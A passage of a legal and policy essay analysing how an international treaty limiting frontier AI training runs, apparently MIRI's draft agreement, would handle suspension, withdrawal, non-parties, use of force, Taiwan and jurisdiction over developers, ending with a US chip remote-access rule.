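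This could work against Norland but not against the United States or China, because the Council must approve each inspection by consensus and those two are its only members at first. MIRI modelled its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's own council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is closer to the Convention, because a majority of its fifteen-member council can order an inspection and the accused state cannot block it alone.

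Without a ruling from the Council, each government has to judge the evidence for itself. MIRI plans for this by letting the United States and China run their own verification efforts with full access to the agreement's data. Suppose the United States is convinced, suspends the limit and resumes training. China's and Japan's legal options then depend on whether the accusation was true.

| The facts | Who may now suspend the limit | Who remains bound |
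|---|---|---|
| Norland broke the limit | The United States, China and Japan | Norland |
| Norland did not, so the United States had no right to resume training | China, Japan and Norland | The United States |

China may suspend without knowing which row is correct. It may do so because Norland cheated or, if Norland did not, because the American run is itself a material breach. A single accusation, true or false, can therefore release every party but one, which is unlikely to keep complying alone.

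The best protection is a fast and trusted way to establish the facts, and a promise not to resume training until inspectors have reported. The inspection should go ahead automatically unless a large majority opposes it. The promise should expire after, say, thirty days, because otherwise the accused state could gain by delaying the inspectors. By waiting a month, the United States would lose part of its lead over China, which recent estimates put at six or seven months. But if the accusation is false, waiting would save the agreement.

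### Clauses that set the response in advance

Article 60 does not specify how far a state may exceed a limit it has suspended. The naval treaties of the 1930s addressed this in provisions known as escalator clauses.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not join that part of the treaty. Under Article 21, if one of the three thought an outside power's shipbuilding threatened its security, it could exceed its own limit for the type of ship concerned. It first had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then add ships in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

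A second treaty, signed in London in March 1936 by the United States, Britain and France, had two such mechanisms for battleships, one of them automatic. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty of 1922 had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. By then Britain, trusting the lower limit, had already started ships designed for 14-inch guns and kept to that design, while the United States changed its new ships to carry 16-inch guns.

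The other mechanism let the parties exceed the limit of 35,000 tons per battleship if a state outside the treaty did so. They first had to give notice and consult for up to three months. In early 1938 Japan was building the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, but would not say whether it was building ships over the limit. The three governments invoked the clause at the end of March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

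These clauses kept the parties under a limit a little longer, until war ended it in 1939. They did not restrain Japan, and the three governments had to choose the new limit without knowing what they were matching. The clauses covered only building by states outside the treaty, though a similar clause could also cover cheating by a party.

For AI, the clause might let each party carry out one monitored run no larger than the run that inspectors had confirmed, after which the old limit would return. If Norland had used 5 × 10^24 operations, the United States could use that many too, but not 10^26. This would suit a government that mainly fears falling behind a rival, because it could match the rival's run. But if a government fears losing control of the systems themselves, matching runs would leave it facing four dangerous models instead of one. That government would do better with a clause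 that takes chips away from the violator, as MIRI's does, and allows matching runs only if that fails.

### Leaving

A party may leave a treaty if the treaty allows it or if all the other parties consent (Article 54). If the treaty has no provision on leaving, then under Article 56 no party may leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, a party must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without a withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed.

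Arms-control treaties usually have a clause that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party must give notice and usually explain what the events were, but no court or council has to agree with its reasons. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states.

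North Korea has used the withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty twice. It gave the required three months' notice on 12 March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal on 11 June with one day left. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice ten years earlier. Many other parties have never accepted this, and the United States still accuses North Korea of violating the treaty. Even if the three months had to start again, they would have ended in April 2003, long before North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. The stronger objection is that North Korea was already breaking the treaty and withdrew to escape the consequences. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving ends a state's future duties but not its responsibility for earlier breaches.

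Russia stopped performing the New START treaty without leaving it. The treaty limited the deployed long-range nuclear weapons of Russia and the United States. Either could withdraw with three months' notice, but the treaty had no provision for suspension. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended it, alleging American violations, while his government promised to keep to the numerical limits. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld some of its own data and notifications. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia complied. Russia did not comply, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

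A suspension like Russia's would do more damage to a limit on AI training than to a missile limit. The United States could still count missile silos from space, but satellites cannot check a training limit. An AI agreement should therefore treat suspending inspections as suspending the limit itself.

### How much notice

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how earlier weapons and environmental treaties end. None of them sets conditions under which it would lapse because its purpose had been fulfilled. They mostly deal with states that want to leave before then. The table lists some of these treaties alongside his proposal and MIRI's. It gives the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as three months, following Article X of that treaty, although Finke gives six.

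| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Has a party used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, after which the treaty ends for all | Japan, in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | United States, in 2001 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | No |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Twelve months, or longer if the state is at war | No |
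| Paris Agreement | One year, but not in the first three years | United States, twice |
| Finke | Four months | |
| MIRI | Twelve months, with removal of chips | |

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit training runs and that some weaker states have not joined. One of these states acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of that state. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. Most of the 86 international agreements that two other researchers had analysed required longer notice, with four months at the 28th percentile.

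This reasoning depends on a high limit. Finke assumes a limit close to what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier run today, so an outsider would have to build a large facility to reach it. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, an outsider with 1,000 H100 chips would reach the limit in about twelve days at full speed, and construction times would hardly matter. Finke also notes that construction may get faster, and that good monitoring of chips might let the parties detect an outsider's preparations in advance.

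MIRI's agreement addresses the opposite danger, that a party leaves to build superintelligence. It requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must help the others confirm that it will be unable to train dangerous systems after it leaves. This includes moving its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable. After leaving, the state could still face sabotage or military strikes if it worked on superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that removing chips goes beyond anything it readily found in earlier treaties.

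The United States and China seem unlikely to obey such a clause. A government that leaves because it wants to train larger models will not first hand over the chips it needs. If the United States left, it would have to remove or disable about three quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing, and the Senate would notice this when asked to approve the agreement. A smaller state that depended on imported chips might comply, since the alternative could be an attack. MIRI suggests stronger mechanisms that would not depend on the departing state's cooperation, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

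Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. A short notice period makes it easier for such a state to leave openly instead, which the remaining parties would at least see. But Finke recommends a withdrawal clause largely because his scenario includes a state outside the agreement, and he would omit the clause if there were no such state. An escalator clause could deal with that outsider directly by letting the parties match its run without leaving the agreement. The notice period could then be closer to MIRI's twelve months, with inspections continuing until the last day.

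### When an indispensable state leaves

Requiring both the United States and China to ratify keeps either from being bound without the other, but only until the treaty enters into force. After that, under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty continues even if it has fewer parties than it needed to start. Article 55 covers only the number of parties, but the treaty also continues if a named state leaves, because Article 42 allows a treaty to end only on a recognised ground, and the loss of a named party is not one.

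Suppose the United States gives twelve months' notice on 1 January 2030 and leaves on 1 January 2031. China is still bound. It cannot use Article 60, because a lawful withdrawal is not a breach. It could claim a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, which Finke thinks might apply if an outsider came close to overtaking the parties. But that article excludes changes the parties foresaw, and parties that agree to a withdrawal clause have foreseen withdrawal. The International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty on this ground.

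China's remaining choice is to give notice too. If it spends three months trying to change Washington's mind and gives notice on 1 April 2030, it remains bound until 1 April 2031, three months longer than the United States. Its only safe course is to give notice at once, and every other party with AI developers has the same reason to hurry. Diplomats might have persuaded the United States to stay, but its threat to leave could lead all these parties to give notice within days.

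Negotiators can opt out of Article 55, and some have. The 1948 Genocide Convention would end if withdrawals left it with fewer than sixteen parties. The Washington Naval Treaty went further. Once Japan had given notice in December 1934, the treaty ended for all five powers two years later, so none of them had to keep scrapping ships while Japan built. A training limit could borrow from the Washington treaty with a clause such as this:

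> If the United States or China gives notice of withdrawal, the parties shall meet within thirty days. If the withdrawal takes effect, the training limit stops binding the other parties on the same day, except any party that has declared it will remain bound. For twelve months after that day, the remaining parties shall continue to declare their chip clusters and admit inspectors. If the state that withdrew rejoins, the training limit binds all parties again thirty days later.

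This clause would let China negotiate for the whole year without risk, because its duty would end on the day the United States left. Inspections would continue among the remaining parties, making it easier for them to agree on a new limit. The clause would also reduce what the United States could expect to gain by leaving. In the earlier example of ten identical states, a state that left raised its gain from 5 to 9 while the other nine stayed bound. If its departure released the others and they stopped cooperating, its gain would fall to zero.

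The exception for parties that choose to remain bound weakens this threat, since a government planning to leave could hope that its rivals would hold back anyway. Dropping the exception would not fully remove that hope, because a government that considers large models too dangerous to build could still keep to the limit voluntarily. The United States and China could also each use the threat of releasing everyone as leverage. Both already have that power in practice, since few governments would keep to a training limit for long after either country left.

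## Reaching states that stay outside

A state that never joins an agreement limiting AI training can train a model of any size without violating it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a non-party without its consent. *Article 34*, a chapter in a commentary on the Convention, bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states but adds that it is not absolute. There are a few narrow legal ways around it. The parties can also leave an outsider legally free but put it at a disadvantage for staying outside.

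### How a non-party can acquire duties

A state can accept a treaty's duty without joining the treaty. Under Article 35, the parties must have intended the provision to bind the outsider, and the outsider must expressly accept the duty in writing. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could promise by letter to keep to a training limit in return for AI chips. Under Article 37, changing that duty would normally require the consent of both the parties and the Emirates. If the parties lowered their limit from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, the Emirates would still be bound only by the old limit, so the letter should include acceptance of later changes.

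A treaty can give rights to non-parties more easily than it can impose obligations on them. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a non-party is presumed to assent to a right unless it indicates otherwise, but a state that uses the right must observe the conditions attached to it. An AI treaty could therefore let non-parties rent computing power for approved purposes if they observe its conditions.

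A treaty rule can also bind non-parties if it becomes customary law (Article 38). The Nuremberg tribunal found that the Hague rules on land warfare had become customary in this way, but it is hard to prove that a rule has done so. Germany signed but never ratified a 1958 convention that favoured dividing the seabed between neighbours along a line equally distant from their coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had accepted this rule by its conduct, and that it had become custom anyway. In 1969 the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It held that a custom needed extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

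For a training limit, those states would be the ones with large AI developers, above all the United States and China. If either kept training above the limit, a custom would be very unlikely to form. A state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is also normally not bound by it.

### What the Security Council can impose

The UN Security Council can bind a UN member even if it has not joined an AI agreement. Members agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 this duty prevails over their obligations under other treaties.

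The UN Security Council usually makes demands of particular states, but in April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which applies to all of them. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to outlaw such activities and to control related materials and exports. India, Israel and Pakistan had to comply, although none had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

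Some governments objected that a council of fifteen states was making law for everyone else. Many states were also slow to obey. The Council asked for a first report within six months, but after two years about sixty states had not sent one.

A similar resolution on AI could require every state to ban private training runs above a set size and to license exports of AI chips. The Council would first have to find that there is a threat to the peace, but it interprets that phrase broadly and applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. The veto is a bigger obstacle. In 2004 none of the five permanent members wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing they wanted by agreeing. Frontier AI developers are themselves non-state actors, so this resolution would restrict some of the largest companies in the United States and China. Even if those two governments agreed,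 Britain, France or Russia could still block it.

| Route | What it needs | Could it bind China against its will? | Could it bind a small state against its will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written acceptance | The state's own consent | No | No |
| Custom | Widespread practice that states accept as law | No, if China objected from the start | Yes, if the state had not objected in time |
| Security Council decision | Nine votes and no veto | No | Yes, unless a permanent member protects it |

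The Council is therefore most useful once its permanent members already accept a limit and want it to cover everyone else.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol affected states that had not joined by restricting trade with them. From 1990 its parties had to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties. Later they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties and importing non-parties' products that contained them, such as refrigerators. These duties bound only the parties, but a refrigerator maker in a non-party could lose both foreign customers and foreign suppliers. The protocol could enter into force only once states with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had joined, so the parties made up most of the market.

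The protocol had about 30 parties when it took effect in 1989, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. The trade limits probably helped. South Korea, which exported goods containing these chemicals, joined in 1992. But China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create a fund for developing countries, and substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming easier to get. This record fits Barrett's theory that trade restrictions make states want to join once enough others have, but the fit doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

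Nuclear suppliers have used a similar method with less success. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines are political commitments. Since 1992, members have been expected to supply nuclear fuel and reactors only to states that put all their nuclear activities under international inspection, with an exception for the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. India refused full inspection for years, even as its reactors ran short of uranium. In 2008 the United States urged the group to exempt India, and it did. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

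AI chips may give suppliers more leverage because so few companies can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Most AI chips also depend on a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support. Chips last only a few years, so an embargo would hurt more over time.

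An embargo would do less at first, because outsiders would keep the chips they already had. It could stop those states from catching up with the frontier, but it could not enforce MIRI's limit, which they could reach with about 1,000 H100 chips. It would also put little pressure on China, which has its own emerging chip industry.

### The objection from trade law

Members of the WTO promise not to discriminate between one another's goods and, in general, not to ban imports or exports. An AI treaty cannot cancel those promises to a WTO member that stays outside it. If the Netherlands let ASML sell chip-making machines to Brazil but not to India because only Brazil had joined the treaty, India could bring a complaint. China filed one in December 2022 over American export controls on chips.

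One of the parties' two main defences would be Article XX of the WTO's agreement on trade in goods, which allows measures necessary to protect human life if they do not discriminate unjustifiably between countries in the same position. The Montreal Protocol fits this condition fairly well because its parties may trade with non-parties they find to be complying with its cuts. No government has brought a trade case against the protocol's limits on trade with non-parties.

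An AI treaty could give the same exemption to an outside state that kept to the training limit and admitted inspectors. The exemption would give that state less reason to join, but the state would already be doing most of what the parties wanted.

The other defence is Article XXI, on security. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States argues that each government judges this for itself. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel disagreed and held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. A friendly state's refusal to sign an AI treaty might not qualify as one. If the Security Council had ordered the embargo, a separate part of Article XXI would cover it.

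A complaint to the WTO would probably not stop an embargo in practice. Its appeals body has not functioned since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. The parties would still be wise to include the exemption, because it also addresses the political objection that they are punishing states merely for not joining.

### What MIRI's draft says about non-parties

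Article I of MIRI's draft allows only parties to own or operate AI chips, or the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, this rule binds only the parties, even though it sounds like a rule for the whole world. If Norland stayed outside the agreement and built its own chips, it would break no duty under it.

The duties that parties do accept are severe for outsiders:

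- They must presume against any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party.
- They may sell it other advanced chips only with authorisation and tracking.
- They must help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence there.

The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and many cars. A non-party's access to everyday electronics could therefore depend on the new agency's permission. This makes the trade-law defence harder, since most of these chips have little to do with training AI.

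The draft still lets outsiders rent AI chips located in party states, under monitoring. MIRI suggests that the parties could withdraw this access too. Keeping it would give outsiders a safe source of AI services and less reason to build their own.

If pressure fails, Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against parties and non-parties alike, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council come first, except in emergencies. The acting state must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or seek to change the target's government. The Executive Council reviews the state's actions afterwards.

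MIRI argues that superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so an exception for states that had not consented would defeat the agreement's purpose. It also argues that governments will use force when they feel threatened enough, whatever a treaty provides. A publicly stated rule would warn a reckless government and might restrain the states that respond.

### Self-defence and the ban on force

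Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. A state may use force on another's territory if the other state consents or the Security Council authorises it. Otherwise it must rely on self-defence under Article 51, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The usual test comes from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

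Article XII of MIRI's draft invokes Article 51, but it requires imminent AI development, not an imminent armed attack. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further by treating any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. According to MIRI, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. A non-party that trained a similar model could therefore become a target without planning to attack anyone.

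States have considered a comparable claim before. In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad and said it had to act before Iraq could build nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

MIRI cites more recent precedents, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments take such action, but not that it is lawful. China, one of the two states meant to lead MIRI's coalition, says such strikes are unlawful. Its representative at the IAEA said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)* (Li, 2025) that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the Charter. After further strikes, Li again called such attacks violations of international law in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador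 Li Song Under the Agenda Item 5(d)* (Li, 2026). China would have to abandon that position to accept Article XII.

A defender of the draft could reply that the test of 1841 suits armies, whose approach other states can see. If a dangerous system might escape control within hours, waiting until harm was certain would make self-defence useless. Some governments already consider whether a state will have another chance to act. But they consider this when they expect an attack, and a government that trains a large model may intend no harm. The argument would be stronger if a system had begun attacking other countries' computers and its government could not or would not stop it.

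The parties cannot solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. Under Article XII they promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. If China bombed a data centre in Norland, that promise might prevent the United States from complaining, but Norland never made the promise and would keep all its rights under the Charter. A party that consented in advance to strikes on its own territory would have a weaker complaint, although lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid if the government later objects.

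MIRI cites Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for using Protective Actions against a state that has withdrawn. Those sanctions bound North Korea through the UN Charter, so they support going to the Council, but they do not show that a treaty can authorise force against a former party.

Cyber sabotage that falls short of force has a slightly better legal basis, because a state may take countermeasures against a wrongdoer. But a non-party that exceeds the training limit has not broken the treaty, so the state taking countermeasures would need to show some other breach, perhaps of the general duty not to let one's territory be used to harm other states. No court has applied that duty to AI training.

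Article XII could even endanger the rest of the agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart even by agreement. The International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. Article 44 does not let the parties save such a treaty by removing the offending clause. A court would probably try to read Article XII as permitting only what the Charter already allows, but then the clause would permit nothing new against a non-party.

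Article 52 of the Vienna Convention creates a related risk, because it makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. If Norland joined only because other parties threatened to bomb its data centres, it could later argue that its consent was never valid. A chip embargo would not normally make the treaty void, because the convention's negotiators condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but left it out of Article 52.

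The safer draft would keep the sanctions and the appeal to the Security Council, and leave any use of force to be governed by the UN Charter. MIRI considered leaving the threat implicit, as is often done in other agreements, but judged that an explicit threat would deter better. The extra deterrence seems small, since a government that fears air strikes already knows which states could carry them out.

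### Taiwan

Taiwan may be willing to cooperate but cannot readily join a UN-style treaty. If the parties to MIRI's agreement treated Taiwan as an outsider, they would by default have to refuse to sell equipment to the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. Treating it as part of China would give Beijing obligations for factories it does not control.

Nuclear inspections offer a way around this. Taiwan's government, the Republic of China, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but lost China's seat at the UN in October 1971. On 6 December that year it signed an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). The agreement took effect on signature and replaced one from 1964.

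The agreement covers only items on agreed lists, chiefly American equipment and nuclear material, and any nuclear material that Taiwan produces or processes with them. Taiwan promises not to use these items for any military purpose, and the IAEA inspects them. The United States suspends its own right to inspect an item while it is on the list, but regains that right if the IAEA can no longer carry out inspections. Any of the three parties can normally end the agreement with six months' notice, though it continues to cover certain nuclear material after that.

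Taiwan has since accepted further commitments without formally joining a treaty. In 1998 it agreed to wider inspections through an exchange of letters, according to *IAEA*, a page by its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission. Its current nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, in force since June 2014 (Nuclear Safety Commission, *Taiwan-U.S*), is between two unofficial offices that handle relations in place of embassies. In his message to Congress (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, 2014), President Obama explained that Taiwan's political status prevents it from formally joining treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States nevertheless regards Taiwan as bound by both.

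These arrangements have depended heavily on American influence. In 1988, when inspections had been under way for years, the United States made Taiwan close a research reactor after a senior nuclear scientist defected with evidence of work towards a nuclear weapon.

An AI version could list Taiwan's chip factories and their most important machines. It could also apply the rule on nuclear material to AI chips, so that every chip made with a listed machine would be covered from the moment of manufacture. Taiwan would have to declare its output, admit inspectors and sell only to approved buyers.

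Taiwan would not have to observe the treaty's training limit unless the arrangement included one. Later changes to the treaty would not bind it automatically. Under the 1971 agreement, the three parties amend their text to match new IAEA rules only if the two governments ask. Taiwan would have no vote on changes to the treaty, and a treaty party such as Japan would have no claim of its own if Taiwan broke the arrangement. Factories that Taiwanese companies run abroad would come under the host countries' duties.

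China's role would be the hardest part to settle. MIRI's draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors, and Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to admit officials from Beijing, so the treaty's technical body would need inspectors of its own. The IAEA had been inspecting in Taiwan for years when Beijing joined the agency in 1984, but under MIRI's draft China could block the arrangement from the start. Negotiators would therefore need China's consent, including to the name used for Taiwan, before opening the treaty for signature.

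## From bound states to bound developers

A training limit in a treaty binds states, not the companies that train nearly all frontier AI models. Those states must then restrain the developers under their jurisdiction, meaning the ones they have the legal authority to regulate. A developer therefore has to obey the limit only if a party to the treaty has jurisdiction over it and has passed a law that covers what it is doing.

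Many states are slow to pass such laws. According to the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must prohibit individuals and companies from doing what the convention bans, such as making chemical weapons. Twenty-seven years after the convention took effect, the OPCW (2024) found that 153 of the 193 parties had put the ban on chemical weapons fully into their own law, and 149 had full penalties for breaking it. A company that made nerve gas in one of the other forty states might break ordinary criminal law, but prosecutors could not charge it under the treaty alone.

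### Grounds of jurisdiction

Territory is a state's strongest basis for jurisdiction. If a data centre is in Norland, Norland can regulate what happens there, whoever owns the building, the chips or the model.

A state can also regulate its own nationals abroad. A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated. In the 1960s Belgium sued Spain over the bankruptcy of Barcelona Traction, an electricity company that operated in Spain and belonged mostly to Belgians but was incorporated in Canada. The International Court of Justice held in 1970 that only Canada could claim for the company's losses. The case was about which state may protect a company, and it does not stop governments from using other tests in their own laws, such as where a company has its headquarters.

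Control matters where a state holds power over a place outside its territory. Under a 1903 lease, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" over Guantánamo Bay, while the United States has "complete jurisdiction and control". A training limit that covered only American territory would not apply to a data centre on the base.

Some governments also regulate foreign companies that sell in their markets, as the EU does through its AI Act. This lets a government keep a model off its market, but does little to stop the company from training it.

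A state can have authority over a developer abroad without having the right to act there. The predecessor of the International Court of Justice held in 1927, in a case about a collision at sea involving the French steamer *Lotus*, that a state may apply its laws to some conduct abroad but may not act on another state's territory without permission. Norland could make it a crime for its citizens to train a very large model in another country, but to arrest them it would have to wait for them to come home or ask for their extradition.

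### How treaties word the duty

The nuclear test ban's wording, "at any place under its jurisdiction or control", suits an explosion, which happens in one place, better than a training run, whose developer, staff and chips may all be in different countries.

Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention bans. It must not permit those activities in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its citizens wherever they are. The rule on citizens covers only "natural persons", so it applies to an executive who breaks the ban abroad but not to the company. According to the OPCW, only 131 parties had fully extended their law beyond their borders in 2024. Under a separate duty, parties must regulate toxic chemicals that also have peaceful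 uses, both on their territory and "anywhere under their jurisdiction or control", as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* puts it.

Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prohibits a party from permitting "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limit. The draft defines neither "entity" nor "jurisdiction", and Article IV does not specify where the training has to take place. The better reading is that a company incorporated in a party state is covered even when it trains abroad, because Article I refers to development within the parties' "borders and jurisdictions", and "jurisdictions" would add nothing if it meant the same as "borders". A government that wanted a narrow duty could still argue that jurisdiction normally means territory.

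### A training run spread over four states

Suppose a company incorporated in state A plans a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations, five times MIRI's limit. A firm from state D owns the chips, which are in a data centre in state B, and rents them to the company. The company's engineers operate them from an office in state C. A, C and D are parties to the agreement that sets the limit, but B is not, so B has no duty to stop the run however the limit is worded.

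| Wording | A (developer) | C (engineers) | D (chip owner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in "any place under its jurisdiction or control" | No duty | Unclear | No duty |
| MIRI's Article IV: "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Must stop the run | Unclear | No duty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII, with that convention's ban on assistance | Must stop what the company does from A, and punish A's citizens who take part in B | Must stop the engineers | Must stop the rental, if the firm manages it from D |
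| MIRI's Article VIII(4), if it covered training | Must stop the funding and supervision | Must stop the engineers | Must stop the supply of chips |

Under the first wording, perhaps nobody has to stop the run, because the computing takes place in B, which none of the parties controls. Other parties could argue that training also takes place wherever the engineers type their commands, but C could reasonably deny it.

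MIRI's Article IV clearly covers only A. The firm from D rents out chips but does not "conduct" the run. The engineers are employees, so a court would probably find that the company conducts the run. C would find it harder to deny a duty if the engineers worked for a subsidiary registered in C, because it would be an entity within C's jurisdiction.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a broader scope because it also bans helping anyone else do what it prohibits. Each party must therefore prohibit any part of that work done on its own territory.

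MIRI wrote Article VIII(4) for this kind of split. The commentary's example is a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. The paragraph forbids parties to assist prohibited research, for example by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips. But it leaves two gaps, both easy to close. A large training run that uses well-known methods might not count as research, and Article IV has no similar paragraph for training. The text is also addressed to the parties themselves, and only the commentary makes clear that they must stop private companies too.

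Closing them matters because A, the only state that Article IV clearly binds here, is badly placed to act. It can fine the company and threaten its executives, but it cannot enter the data centre. C could order the engineers to log off that afternoon, and D could tell its firm to cut the company's access.

Another paragraph of Article IV goes too far in the opposite direction. It requires a party that discovers a run above the limit to report it and "halt" it, but does not mention jurisdiction. Read literally, this would require C to halt a run it discovered in B, even if nobody in C was involved.

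The company could also set up a subsidiary in B that buys its own chips and hires local engineers. A could then say that the developer was B's company, and a rule on citizens would catch nobody. Negotiators could deal with this by covering a company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership:

> Each Party shall prohibit by law any training run above the limit that takes place on its territory or in a place under its control. It shall also prohibit such a run anywhere by a company that has its registered office or headquarters in that Party, or whose ultimate parent does. Persons on its territory, and its citizens and companies abroad, shall not supply money, chips or staff to such a run.

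### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States already uses an ultimate-parent test for AI chips. Its latest rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

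The rule does treat data centres in five countries differently depending on who receives the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the receiving company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. This exemption requires shipment reports, which are monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

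A second part of the rule applies worldwide and depends on the customer. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macao or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. One H100 chip counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

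| Data centre | Customer | Does the new rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, American owner | American company | No, but someone must report |
| Malaysia, Malaysian owner | Malaysian company | Yes |
| Malaysia, American owner | Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| Japan, Japanese owner | Japanese company | No |
| Japan, Japanese owner | Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |

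National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the practice that the rule responds to. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in neighbouring countries, and data centres opened there to serve them. The rule also covers access through an intermediary and chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre abroad starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. Those that already did so have ninety days, until 17 February 2027. The bureau exempts systems that recommend products or posts to customers.

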